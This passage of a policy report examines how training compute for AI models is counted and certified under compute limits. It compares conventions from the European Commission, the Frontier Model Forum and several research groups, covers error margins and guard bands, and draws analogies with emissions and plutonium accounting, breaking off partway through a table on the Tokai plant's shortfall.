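The Frontier Model Forum leaves out discarded versions and branches because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues agree and compare such experiments to published research, which also helps later models without appearing in their totals. Casper and colleagues reply that trying several versions and keeping the best is part of how developers make a good model.

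The reply is strongest when a company trains five complete versions of a model and releases the best one. The Commission counts the compute used to generate 90 rejected text samples because they were necessary for choosing the other 10, and the same reasoning seems to apply to the four rejected models. The Commission exempts compute that helped only through "lessons learnt by humans", but it isn't clear that choosing the best model counts as such a lesson.

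If every failed run counts towards the total, two identical models can have very different totals because one team made more mistakes. A developer near a limit would then have a reason to skip small test runs that might reveal a problem early. Casper and colleagues concede that some basic research will always be hard to assign to a particular model.

The case for leaving out recomputation is better, because recomputation doesn't make the model any more capable. Casper and colleagues include it under their rule of counting the compute a developer actually uses, and they object to the Forum's exclusions as loopholes, but a developer would seem to gain little by hiding repeated arithmetic. The main drawback of the exclusion is that a developer that relies on the chips' counters has to subtract the repeated operations, and an inspector has to check the subtraction.

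Merged models can produce a larger disagreement than any of these. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 operations each and combines them into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission adds the compute used to train all ten, which gives 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, which gives 10^25, because they argue that combining models mostly reuses the models' existing abilities. They admit that a developer could hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. If a developer instead averages the weights of models trained on different data, Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once and add the separate training of each model.

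### Safety work and number formats

Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a compute limit doesn't discourage it. The developer would need a rigorous justification that auditors could examine. Erben and colleagues oppose the exemption because safety training often also improves a model's abilities, and the two are hard to separate.

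An exemption for safety training would probably remove too little compute to justify the disputes it would cause. Erben and colleagues estimate that all the supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, most of it unrelated to safety, took about 1% of the compute used for pre-training. The Commission takes a simpler approach, counting the training but leaving out evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

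There is more agreement about number formats. The Commission, the Forum, and Erben and colleagues all count an operation once, whether it uses 8 bits or 32. Erben and colleagues explain that, for the same number of operations, models trained at higher precision perform only marginally better.

They depart from this for BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with very simple operations, and suggest lowering the factor of 6 in the architecture-based formula to as little as 0.16. However, they get 0.16 by dividing 6 by the ratio of the two designs' energy use, which doesn't give a number of operations. Under a fixed limit, that substitution would let a developer train about 38 times as long.

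### One project under four conventions

In an invented project, a company trains a teacher model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, then uses another 2.5 × 10^24 to generate private training texts with it and keeps one text in ten. It pre-trains the main model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and uses 1.2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, including rollouts. Failed runs take another 1.5 × 10^24. In this example, all figures are exact and exclude recomputation. The table is in units of 10^24 FLOP.

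| Item | Amount spent | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Private synthetic data | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Training the teacher | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Failed runs | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **15.2** | **10.7** | **8.2** | **8.2** | **15.2** |

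The model is above a limit of 10^25 under the Commission's rules and those of Casper and colleagues, and below it under the other two sets of rules. The Forum's column shows the total if the company leaves out synthetic data, for which the brief has no rule. If the company included it, the Forum's total would also be 10.7 × 10^24. The most natural reading of wording like California's would give 8.2 × 10^24.

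The European result depends on whether the discarded texts count. If the company had to count only the tenth it kept, its total would be 8.45 × 10^24 operations. It could also reduce its total to 8.2 × 10^24 by publishing the whole dataset.

The largest total is 85% above the smallest, even though none of the measurements is wrong. A careful developer's measurement error is about 10%, which would put Erben and colleagues' figure between 7.4 and 9.0 × 10^24 and the Commission's between 9.6 and 11.8 × 10^24, so the two ranges don't overlap. Better chip logs would not reduce the differences between the totals. Recomputation could increase them, because the broadest total would rise to about 17.5 × 10^24 if the chips repeated the whole forward pass during pre-training.

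The same convention can also produce different totals. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave small items out of detailed tracking if together they make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. Reinforcement learning is 15% of the project's 8.2 × 10^24, so the company might report only 7 × 10^24. At the full 20%, a company could report 10^25 for a model that took 1.25 × 10^25. The Forum allows 5% for approximations, which is much safer near a limit.

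The same study recommends that developers average their hardware-based and architecture-based estimates, but the main text specifies the geometric mean and the annex specifies the harmonic mean. Across a set of published models, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4. If the estimates are 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, which differ by that factor, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^25, above the 10^25 limit, and the harmonic mean is 9.92 × 10^24, below it.

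Narrow counting can make measurement easier, as in the example, where it avoids tracing the teacher and the failed runs. But it can also add work, because a hardware-based estimate includes every operation the chips performed. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that such an estimate can't show which technique used which operations, so a developer with a long list of exclusions needs separate logs to prove each one. Broad counting avoids some of that work but needs a rule for where the project began.

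For a ban, the Commission's approach seems the best starting point because it counts the activities that a developer could most easily move its compute to. It would need a narrower exemption for public data and a rule for compute-intensive teacher models.

### Where one model ends and another begins

A total must also be assigned to a specific model, and developers now update their models continually. The Commission treats all development from the start of the large pre-training run, including training after release, as part of the same model. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that further training by the original developer never creates a new model.

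A certificate can therefore go out of date even if its figure was correct when issued. Suppose a company certifies a model at 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP a month to update it. The total passes 10^25 FLOP in the eighth month. Starting a new pre-training run doesn't necessarily reset the count, because if the developer initialises the new model with existing weights, the Commission includes the compute used to produce them.

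To limit the paperwork this creates, the Frontier Model Forum proposes that when several variants of one model exceed a threshold, developers report only the best one every six months and judge for themselves which is best. That may be enough for a disclosure law, but under a ban, any variant that exceeds the limit is a violation, even if it performs worse than the others.

Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the AI Act doesn't settle who is then responsible. The European Commission therefore addressed the question in its guidelines. The modifier normally becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's legal duties, if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as an exceptional case that doesn't cover most fine-tuning.

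The one-third rule is relative because the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed limit would catch minor changes to large models while missing major changes to small ones. The Commission seems to have changed its mind, since an earlier version set the limit at roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP for every model, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the final rule allows about 4,000 times as much compute.

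The rule leaves a gap at the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.9 × 10^24, just under a third of the original amount. The resulting model took 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, but on compute alone neither company has to notify the Commission. The first company would have had to notify it if it had done all the training itself. The one-third figure is only an indication, and the Commission can still step in if the model's capabilities change significantly. A treaty ban would need to count the two amounts together, because otherwise companies could split a forbidden training run between them.

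The modifier's limit also depends on the original developer's figure, so if that figure is 10% too low, the limit is too. If the modifier can neither learn nor estimate the figure, the Commission sets the limit at a third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. In the example, the original model is below 10^25, so its modifier's limit would fall from 3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22, about 90 times lower. The modifier therefore has a strong reason to ask the original developer for its figure, but the rule doesn't require the developer to provide it.

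### What the certificate would have to name

Besides the number, the certificate an officer signs would therefore have to name the counting convention and its version, because a later edition may count differently. It would also need to identify the model, list the variants covered, and give the date or saved checkpoint at which the count stops. If the developer started from existing weights, the certificate should identify those too.

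A certificate should state the amount of compute in each exclusion as well as naming it. The officer in the invented project could certify 10.7 × 10^24 FLOP under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, and state that this leaves out 3 × 10^24 for the teacher model and 1.5 × 10^24 for failed runs. An inspector who thinks the teacher model should count can add it and get 13.7 × 10^24. They would still disagree about the law, but the inspector would have no reason to suspect that the company had hidden anything. The excluded amounts can be rougher than the main figure, as long as the certificate marks them as estimates.

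Casper and colleagues propose a compute-accounting standard under which developers would produce an itemised report that auditors can check, with reasons for each estimate and exemption. They compare the report to company accounts, in which companies routinely estimate the "fair value" of assets. Regulators or standards bodies would publish acceptable methods, error margins and document templates, and revise the rules every three to six months.

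They also recommend a separate threshold for development cost. A developer that buys data may not know how many operations went into producing it, but it will have an invoice showing the price. The two thresholds would limit each other's loopholes, since synthetic data takes a lot of compute even though it is cheap, and data written by people is expensive but takes no compute.

Erben and colleagues list the supporting records: the chips assigned to each phase of training, utilisation, training time, the model's architecture, and the assumptions behind the estimate. The Commission already expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

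None of these proposals is a finished standard. Erben and colleagues found no standard method that works across different model designs and ways of training, and Casper and colleagues leave the detailed rules to later work. Frequent revision is also hard to reconcile with criminal liability, because a training run can last for months and the rules might change before it ends. One solution is to apply the convention in force when a run starts to the whole run.

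## What an officer can truthfully certify

Even when a treaty has settled which operations to count, the officer has only an estimate of how many there were. She can't truthfully swear that training a model took exactly 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but she can state what she believes the total to be, how her company calculated it, and how far off it might be. The law must then specify how much error is acceptable. The European Union already has a rule on this, which a treaty could adopt or improve.

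### The European 30% margin

The European Commission lets a developer use any estimation method, as long as the result is, in the developer's "best judgement", accurate within "an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". The developer must also document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission on the draft in the German parliament's lobby register, had argued that no standard method existed and that companies should be able to rely on robust estimates if they could explain them.

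The word "overall" means the margin covers all the errors together, so a developer can't claim 30% for utilisation and another 30% for running time. The 5% in the Frontier Model Forum's brief covers small operations that a developer chooses to leave out, such as layer normalisation, not measurement errors.

"Best judgement" makes the rule depend on what the developer believes. A company that reports a figure 40% too low has still followed the rule if it had good reason to think its error was under 30%, while a company whose guess happens to be only 5% off has broken it if it had no idea whether the guess was any good. The guidelines give no confidence level, so "accurate within 30%" could mean "almost certainly" or "more likely than not". A 95% chance that the true figure lies within the margin implies a standard error (the typical size of the error) of about 15%, and a two-in-three chance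 implies about 30%.

The phrase "of the reported estimate" means that the 30% margin is calculated from the reported figure. A report of 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore covers true totals from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. If the margin were 30% of the true total instead, the same report would cover totals up to 1.29 × 10^25. The Commission's wording is therefore stricter about understatement, which is the error that matters under a limit. It is also easier to apply, because nobody knows the true total.

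Read literally, though, the wording would let a developer that knows its model took 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP report 9 × 10^24, because the true figure is within 30% of the reported one. The Commission can hardly have meant this, since a number that the developer believes to be wrong isn't its estimate. The developer would also know that it had crossed the threshold, so the AI Act would require it to notify the Commission, whatever the non-binding guidelines allow. A treaty with a criminal penalty should rule out such reports explicitly, for example by requiring the reported figure to be the developer's central estimate, the one it considers as likely to be too high as too low.

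If a developer reports more than about 7.7 × 10^24, the true total could exceed 10^25, because 7.7 × 1.3 is just over 10. In Europe, a developer whose estimate falls between those two numbers normally files nothing. But the Commission says that a developer may have to notify it before training ends if crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely". With a standard error of 15%, an estimate of 9 × 10^24 leaves a 23% chance that the true total is above 10^25. It is unclear whether 23% counts as reasonably likely. Erben and colleagues ask regulators for clear standards on the closely related question of when a developer has "reasonable certainty" that it will cross.

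The margin may change. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when practical experience, technology or court rulings require it, although in May 2026 its own page still listed only the July 2025 text. Outsiders may be slow to learn how the Commission treats a figure inside the margin. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical dialogues with companies. The office expects these to intensify after August 2026, and plans to use its formal powers when they are not enough.

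### Guard bands and who bears the risk

Laboratories have the same problem whenever a measurement falls near a legal limit. They choose a decision rule in advance for how to account for the uncertainty. A standard reference is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) by JCGM, an international committee on measurement. It presents two kinds of rule, simple acceptance and guard bands, according to *ILAC publishes revision of ILAC Guidance on Conformity and Decision Rules*, a notice from Eurachem, a European network for analytical chemistry.

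Under simple acceptance, an inspector compares the measured value with the limit and ignores the uncertainty. The testing company TÜV Rheinland warns that the chance of a wrong decision is as high as 50% for a result right at the limit. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the British accreditation body UKAS, explains why simple acceptance criteria can't define a valid decision rule on their own. For training compute, simple acceptance would let a company with hardly any logs pass on the same terms as a company with complete ones.

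The European rule is a version of simple acceptance, because a developer compares its estimate with 10^25 and acts on the result. The 30% margin improves on simple acceptance alone by capping the estimate's uncertainty. Even so, if a developer reports 9.9 × 10^24 with a standard error of 15%, its true compute is almost as likely to be above the threshold as below it.

A guard band is a margin kept below the limit, so that measurement error is unlikely to hide a breach. Laboratories typically accept a 2% or 5% chance of passing something that is really over the limit, according to the calibration blog ISOBudgets' *Guard Banding*. At 5%, if the errors follow a bell curve, the reported figure R must satisfy

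R × (1 + 1.645 × s) ≤ T

where T is the limit and s is the relative standard error. The 1.645 is the number of standard errors that leaves 5% of a bell curve in one tail. For s = 15%, the bracket comes to 1.247, so R must stay below about 80% of the limit.

By the same arithmetic, an inspector who wants 95% confidence that a model exceeded the limit needs a measured figure well above it. The table gives both boundaries for a limit of 10^25 FLOP, in units of 10^24 FLOP.

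| Standard error | Highest figure that supports "below the limit" | Lowest figure that supports "above the limit" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.2 | 10.9 |
| 10% | 8.6 | 12.0 |
| 15% | 8.0 | 13.3 |
| 30% | 6.7 | 19.7 |

The officer with a figure of 9 × 10^24 can say with 95% confidence that her model is below the limit only if the figure's standard error is under 6.8%. A developer with good logs could achieve that, but one that merely meets the European margin could not. The inspectors' count of 1.1 × 10^25 would establish a breach at the same confidence if its standard error was 5%, but not if it was 10%.

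The choice of boundary depends on which mistake is worse. LabRulez's *Use of uncertainty in compliance*, a summary of guidance for laboratories, contrasts a rule for nickel in steel, which emphasises correct acceptance, with a rule for a banned substance, which emphasises correct rejection. A steel buyer wants to be sure that the batches it accepts meet the specification, while an authority that punishes people over a banned substance needs to know that the violation is real.

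Under ISO 14253-1, a standard for checking manufactured parts, measurement uncertainty counts against whoever has to prove the claim. A supplier has to show that a part is inside the limit by more than the uncertainty, and a customer who rejects the part has to show that it is outside by more than the uncertainty. A compute treaty needs both kinds of proof. Under the same rule, the officer would bear the uncertainty when she certifies that a model is below the limit, and a prosecutor would bear it when trying to prove a breach.

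With a standard error of 10%, a figure between 8.6 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 can't prove whether training exceeded the limit. It could justify a better measurement or an order to pause training, but it wouldn't support an officer's certification that training stayed within the limit or a conviction for exceeding it.

ISO/IEC (2012), a republication of the JCGM text, calls the chance of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. Here the producer is the developer, and the consumer is everyone the treaty protects. Simple acceptance splits the risk between them. A guard band below the limit puts most of the risk on the developer, which gives up a fifth of its permitted compute if its standard error is 15%. A guard band above the limit puts most of it on the public, because a measured figure could then be up to a third over the limit before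 anyone could act. No single rule suits every kind of test, according to ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), as quoted in slides by Hong Kong's Innovation and Technology Commission. For a ban meant to prevent a catastrophe, the developer seems the right party to bear the risk at certification, since it can reduce the risk by keeping better logs or training a little less.

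A guard band covers only the errors someone has included in s, so it would not have helped with the NVIDIA job whose software reported 2.9 times the corrected utilisation.

### Four forms of certificate

An officer could sign at least four kinds of statement about the same model, and a different discovery would make each one false.

| Form | Example | What makes it false |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | "The model took 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP" | Literally, any other total; read as an estimate, the officer's belief in a different figure |
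| Range with a confidence level | "We are 95% confident that it took between 8.1 and 9.9 × 10^24" | Evidence that doesn't support the range, or a known reason for doubt that the officer left out |
| Limit not exceeded | "It took less than 10^25" | A true total of 10^25 or more |
| Named method followed | "We calculated the total by method M from complete logs" | A departure from the method, or missing logs |

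**A single number** with no qualification is the worst thing to sign. Written to two significant digits, 9.0 × 10^24 implies that the total lies between 8.95 and 9.05 × 10^24, a precision of about 0.6%, and no developer can measure that well. If read literally, almost every honest certificate would be false. A court would probably read the number as an estimate, but then the certificate's truth would depend on how much error the reader thinks an estimate allows, so the certificate might as well state the error.

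**A range with a confidence level** is more honest, but harder to prove false. If a company issues 20 correct certificates at 95% confidence, it should expect the true total to fall outside the range about once, so a single miss would not show that the company had misstated its confidence. Four or more misses would happen by chance less than 2% of the time if the errors are independent. A prosecutor with only one certificate would have to challenge the reasoning behind the range. A careless company could also protect itself with an uninformatively wide range, such as 10^23 to 10^26, so a treaty would need to set a maximum width.

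**A statement that the limit was not exceeded** directly addresses whether the company complied with a ban. It also reveals the least about the company's technology, and an error that leaves the total far below the limit doesn't make it false. But if an officer's figure is 9 × 10^24 with a standard error of 15%, the statement has a 23% chance of being false, even if she did everything properly. Signing only when the figure is below the guard band reduces that chance to 5% or less. The statement also gives inspectors no number to check, and it leaves the company without a certified starting point when it later trains the model further.

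**A statement that the company followed a named method** is the one an officer can best verify before she signs. She can ask whether the logs from every data centre are there and whether the engineers used the required peak speed. If both answers are yes, the statement is true, even if the total is later found to be wrong. That protects honest officers, but it also lets them truthfully sign when a faulty method produces a wrong total, as with the formulas in NVIDIA's shared software. The statement also needs a detailed method to refer to, and no finished standard exists yet.

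A combination would work better than any of the four alone. Suppose the officer's engineers have good logs and an estimate with a standard error of 5%. She could sign: "Using the Commission's 2025 convention and the logs listed in the annex, our central estimate is 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, with a standard error of 5%. We are at least 95% confident that the total is below 10^25." If the company used a data centre for the run but the annex omits its logs, the first sentence is false. If her engineers told her that the standard error was 15%, both sentences are false.

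Suppose instead that she reported everything correctly, but a better measurement later gives 1.02 × 10^25. The company exceeded the limit and should be held responsible, but nothing she signed was untrue. If she had simply certified that the model was below 10^25, her statement would have been false.

### Forecasts before a run and figures after it

The example assumes training is over. An officer would have to sign some certificates earlier, because a ban is of little use if inspectors learn about a training run only when it ends. Erben and colleagues identify six "knowledge points" at which a developer learns more about the compute a model will need.

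| Knowledge point | Usual timing | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Very high uncertainty |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Substantial uncertainty |
| Scaling experiments (small trial runs) | 2–6 weeks before | Some uncertainty, and the method may change |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Little; estimates have high confidence |
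| Training start | First day | Less, because direct measurement begins |
| Training completion | Typically 2–6 months later | Nothing, according to the study |

The study recommends that developers first notify the regulator when they commit resources, at which point the plan is firm but they haven't yet used most of the compute. It gives inconsistent timings for this point. The table puts it at up to two weeks before training, while the summary gives one to three weeks in one place and three to four in another. Developers would then make a more detailed submission when training is complete and another when the model is final.

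Erben and colleagues describe the figure at completion as having "complete certainty", which is too strong. By then the company no longer has to predict how much compute it will use, but its measurement of that compute is still uncertain.

Before a run, changes to the plan are often a bigger problem than measurement error. If the company has fixed the model's design and the number of training tokens, it can calculate quite accurately how many operations the run will require. Unexpectedly low utilisation would make the run take longer, but wouldn't change that number. But if the company decides to use just over 25% more data because the model is still improving, a run planned at 8 × 10^24 FLOP will pass 10^25.

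A forecast and a final figure therefore need different tests of truth. A forecast describes the company's plan, so it is false if the officer knew that the company intended something else, but a later change of plan doesn't make it false. A final figure describes what has already happened, so a change of plan can't excuse an error in it.

Forecasts and final figures need different tolerances. The Commission applies a 30% tolerance to both, but only forecasts justify that margin, because compute is hard to estimate before a run ends. A treaty could keep 30% for forecasts and set something like 10% for final figures, which a developer with full logs should be able to meet for the main training run. Figures for reinforcement learning and synthetic data might need a wider tolerance at first, because there is less evidence to support them.

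A wide tolerance for forecasts needn't permit a breach, because a developer that monitors its compute can stop a run that is using more than planned. Under a ban, the forecast could include a stopping point, inside the guard band, that the developer may not pass without a new certificate. If the developer later wanted to use 25% more data, it would have to revise the forecast first, and a limit of 10^25 would not allow the increase.

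This works less well for models that a company trains continuously. Erben and colleagues note that the company does not commit to such training at a single moment, and suggest tying notification to the decision to adopt a training programme that will cross the threshold within a set period. Such training also has no definite point of completion, so the company would have to issue final figures at regular intervals.

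### Whether a tolerance becomes an allowance

One objection to publishing a tolerance is that companies could exploit it. If a treaty bans training above 10^25 FLOP but accepts errors of 30%, a company may plan a run of 1.3 × 10^25, report 10^25, and blame measurement error if anyone finds out. Competitors would do the same, and the real limit would be 1.3 × 10^25.

One response is that this wouldn't matter much. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, and at that pace 30% is about two months of growth. The treaty's drafters could also set the limit lower to compensate. But that would concede the objection and reward the companies most willing to misreport.

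A better answer is to apply the tolerance only to the reported figure. It should determine whether the officer's figure was acceptable as an estimate, not whether a model above the limit is lawful. A company that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and reports that figure has certified accurately but has still broken the ban.

Guard bands reverse the incentive, because a company that has to subtract its uncertainty from the limit can use less compute if it measures poorly. Reducing the standard error from 15% to 5% would raise the highest figure it can certify from 8.0 × 10^24 to 9.2 × 10^24, allowing 15% more training. That could easily justify paying for better logs. But the company would also gain by claiming a 5% standard error it hadn't achieved. Inspectors would have to check the claimed error as well as the total, or the treaty could assign a fixed guard band to each approved method.

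Developers would still cluster near the new boundary, and those just below it might avoid minor safety changes to stay there. The industry submission on the European guidelines warned that counting later modifications towards the threshold could have this effect. With a guard band, the pressure to avoid such changes would start at 8 or 9 × 10^24 instead of 10^25. A company can avoid the problem, but only if it leaves room for later work in its forecast before training.

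Requiring a central estimate also bars a company from understating its total by picking the low end of a plausible range. If its records support any utilisation from 36% to 44%, it should report the total for about 40%, not for 36%. If it always picks the low end, its errors will all fall on the same side, which inspectors can test for across many certificates but not from one. For a single model, the best evidence would be the company's own working papers, particularly any higher estimates it discarded.

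A tighter tolerance on a company's combined total would also help. Suppose a company certifies ten models at 8 × 10^24 FLOP each, with independent standard errors of 15%. The errors partly cancel, so the standard error of the combined total is only 4.7%, or 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If every model took 15% more compute than certified, the combined total would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP too low, which is more than the limit for a single model. Each certificate would look acceptable on its own, but a gap that large in the total would be unlikely to arise by chance. An honest company could produce the same gap by using one wrong formula for all ten models, so the gap would be a reason to examine the company's method before accusing anyone.

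## How emissions and nuclear accounting limit error

Operators of power stations and plutonium plants have much the same problem as the compute officer. They must report a physical quantity that nobody can measure exactly, and a regulator must decide whether a discrepancy comes from the instruments, a mistake or a crime. In this respect, their rules are a better guide to compute than financial reporting rules, because a company can count its cash exactly. These rules were not written for AI, so they apply to compute only by analogy.

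### Two limits on an emissions report

Under the EU Emissions Trading System, power stations, steelworks and other industrial sites must surrender one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Most calculate their emissions from the fuel they burn, and an independent verifier checks the annual report. The rules set separate limits for measurement uncertainty and for misstatements.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) sets the uncertainty limits in "tiers". For the quantity of fuel burned, the maximum uncertainty is 7.5% at tier 1, 5% at tier 2, 2.5% at tier 3 and 1.5% at tier 4. A gas-burning site normally needs at least tier 2 if it emits up to 50,000 tonnes a year, and tier 4 if it emits more than 500,000 tonnes. The authorities can accept a lower tier if the normal one is technically impossible or unreasonably expensive.

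These percentages apply at 95% confidence, so a limit of 1.5% implies a standard error of about 0.8%. The Commission could have set a confidence level for its 30% margin on AI compute in the same way.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) sets the limits on misstatements. The materiality level is 5% of reported emissions for sites that emit up to 500,000 tonnes a year, and 2% for larger ones. The regulation defines a misstatement as an omission, misrepresentation or error in the reported data, not counting the uncertainty that the monitoring rules permit. The table applies both limits to two invented sites.

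| | Small site | Large power station |
|---|---|---|
| Reported emissions | 40,000 tonnes | 2,000,000 tonnes |
| Permitted uncertainty in fuel quantity | 5%, or 2,000 tonnes | 1.5%, or 30,000 tonnes |
| Materiality level | 5%, or 2,000 tonnes | 2%, or 40,000 tonnes |

Suppose the small site emitted 41,500 tonnes, 1,500 more than it reported. If the gap arose because a fuel meter read slightly low but within its permitted uncertainty, the report contains no misstatement. If someone forgot to include a backup boiler, the gap is a misstatement, but it is 3.75% of reported emissions and so below the materiality level. If the power station leaves out 50,000 tonnes, its error is only 2.5%, but that is material. The stricter percentage makes sense for large sites because 2% of the power station's emissions is as much as the small site reports for a whole year.

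The materiality level helps determine whether the verifier can approve a report, but errors below it can still have consequences. The verifier adds up all the misstatements, and even a small one is material if it could affect how the authority treats the report. The operator also has to correct smaller misstatements that the verifier points out.

According to Better Regulation's *Article 19 Uncertainty assessment*, the verifier checks the information used to calculate uncertainty, so an operator can't excuse a mistake just by claiming to have a poor meter. The verifier must also report any breach of the monitoring rules, even if the authority approved the operator's monitoring plan.

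### The Acid Rain Program's tests and certificate

The US Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990 to reduce pollution from power stations, relies more on instruments. Coal-fired plants generally have to measure sulphur dioxide continuously in the chimney. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's regulations, a plant checks its monitor every day against a gas of known concentration. Once or twice a year, testers also compare it with a separate reference method in at least nine runs. The result is

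relative accuracy = (d + c) / R

where R is the average reference reading, d is the average difference between the two methods, and c is an allowance for chance variation between the runs. The limit is 10%. If the reference method averages 500 parts per million, the monitor averages 485 and c is 10, the relative accuracy is (15 + 10)/500, or 5%, and the monitor passes.

The plant still has to correct the monitor's readings. The difference of 15 is larger than the allowance of 10, so chance is unlikely to explain it, and the monitor probably reads low. The plant must multiply its later readings by 1 + 15/485, or about 1.03. If the monitor reads high, the plant doesn't get to adjust its readings down.

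A compute treaty could use the same rule. If chip counters showed that a developer's software consistently understated utilisation by 3%, the developer would have to raise its figure by 3%, even though the error was well within the tolerance.

The program also discourages plants from losing data. When a monitor stops working, the plant fills the gap with substitute values, which become less favourable as the share of missing hours grows. If the monitor has worked for less than 80% of the required time, the plant must use the highest concentration it could emit.

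The owners appoint one person, the designated representative, to sign the plant's submissions. The representative certifies under penalty of law that she has personally examined the information and asked the people with primary responsibility for obtaining it. She also certifies that the information is, to the best of her knowledge and belief, true, accurate and complete, and that she knows a false statement can lead to a fine or imprisonment.

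The representative swears that she has made inquiries and believes the reported figures, while the regulations set how accurate the instruments must be. A compute officer could sign a very similar statement.

### Why a plutonium account never balances exactly

Reprocessing plants dissolve used reactor fuel to recover the plutonium in it. Much of the plutonium is in liquids and powders, which the operator has to measure because it can't count them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks whether anyone has diverted the material to weapons. One of its main tools is material unaccounted for (MUF), the difference between the stock in the books and the stock that the operator measures:

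MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the measured stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the measured stock at the end. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and measures 580 kg at the end. By its records, the plant should have 600 kg, so MUF is 20 kg.

All four measurements contain errors, so this doesn't mean that 20 kg is missing. The IAEA combines these errors into a standard error for MUF, written σ, and typically treats a gap of more than two or three times σ as statistically significant. If nothing is missing and the errors follow a bell curve, a test at 2σ gives a false alarm in about one case in 22, and a test at 3σ in about one in 370, counting both apparent losses and apparent gains.

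The benchmark for the standard error (σ) at a plutonium reprocessing plant is 1%, or 80 kg for a plant that handles eight tonnes a year. The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, is 8 kg. The standard error at such a plant is therefore ten times the amount inspectors are looking for.

With σ at 80 kg, a test at 2σ raises an alarm when the apparent loss exceeds 160 kg. The chance of an alarm is 2.3% if nothing is missing and only 2.9% if someone has taken 8 kg. For a 90% chance of an alarm, about 263 kg would have to be missing, or 33 significant quantities. Even at a plant with measurements ten times more precise, an 8 kg theft would set off the alarm only 16% of the time.

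Eight tonnes is a realistic figure. Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) gave it as the possible annual plutonium output of Japan's Rokkasho plant, and claimed that inspectors could not detect the theft of tens of kilograms a year. SRS Watch (2023), another campaign group, cites the Japanese utilities' lower estimate of 6.6 tonnes, which would make the 1% error 66 kg. Greenpeace is right that accounting alone could not detect such a theft, but inspectors also use seals, cameras and visits.

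The 1% benchmark dates from the 1970s, and the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) says nobody has revised it since. A modern plant may do better. The target values cover individual measurements, such as weighing a container or analysing a sample. They give the random and systematic errors an ordinary plant laboratory should be able to achieve, and they aren't legal requirements.

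The agency derives the values from more than 30 years of paired measurements, in which an operator and an inspector measured the same material. Outside experts then review the values. Nothing comparable exists for compute yet, but such a table would need data like NVIDIA's comparison of software and chip counters on 608 training jobs.

The IAEA also studies how someone could exploit the uncertainty. In "diversion into MUF", a thief takes plutonium without falsifying the records and hopes the measurement error will hide the loss. A plant can also use unchecked entries for waste, losses or corrections, which the agency calls "MUF tuners", to adjust its MUF to a convenient value. The exclusions in a compute total could work the same way. A developer slightly over the limit could relabel part of its training as a failed experiment, and every measurement in the report would still be accurate.

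### The 206 kilograms at Tokai

On 28 January 2003, Japan's government announced that the plutonium extracted at its Tokai reprocessing plant since 1977 was 206 kg less than expected, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). The plant had extracted about 6,890 kg. The newspaper Dawn reported that enough plutonium for 25 nuclear bombs was unaccounted for, but attributed most of the deficit to poor measurement and miscalculation.

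The announced 206 kg was what inspectors call a shipper/receiver difference, not MUF, because nobody had measured the plutonium in the fuel before it arrived at Tokai. It was the accumulated difference between the amount the power stations calculated their reactors had produced and the amount Tokai measured after dissolving the fuel. The same kind of gap can appear between an architecture-based estimate of compute and an independent measurement from the chips.

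The science ministry (MEXT) published its final explanation on 1 April 2003 in *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況*, a report on improvements to Tokai's accounting.

| Amount | Explanation |
|---|---|
| 106 kg | Went into tanks of liquid waste with residue from the filters, by a route that bypassed the measuring tank |
| 29 kg | Lost through radioactive decay before 1994, which the accounts had not deducted |
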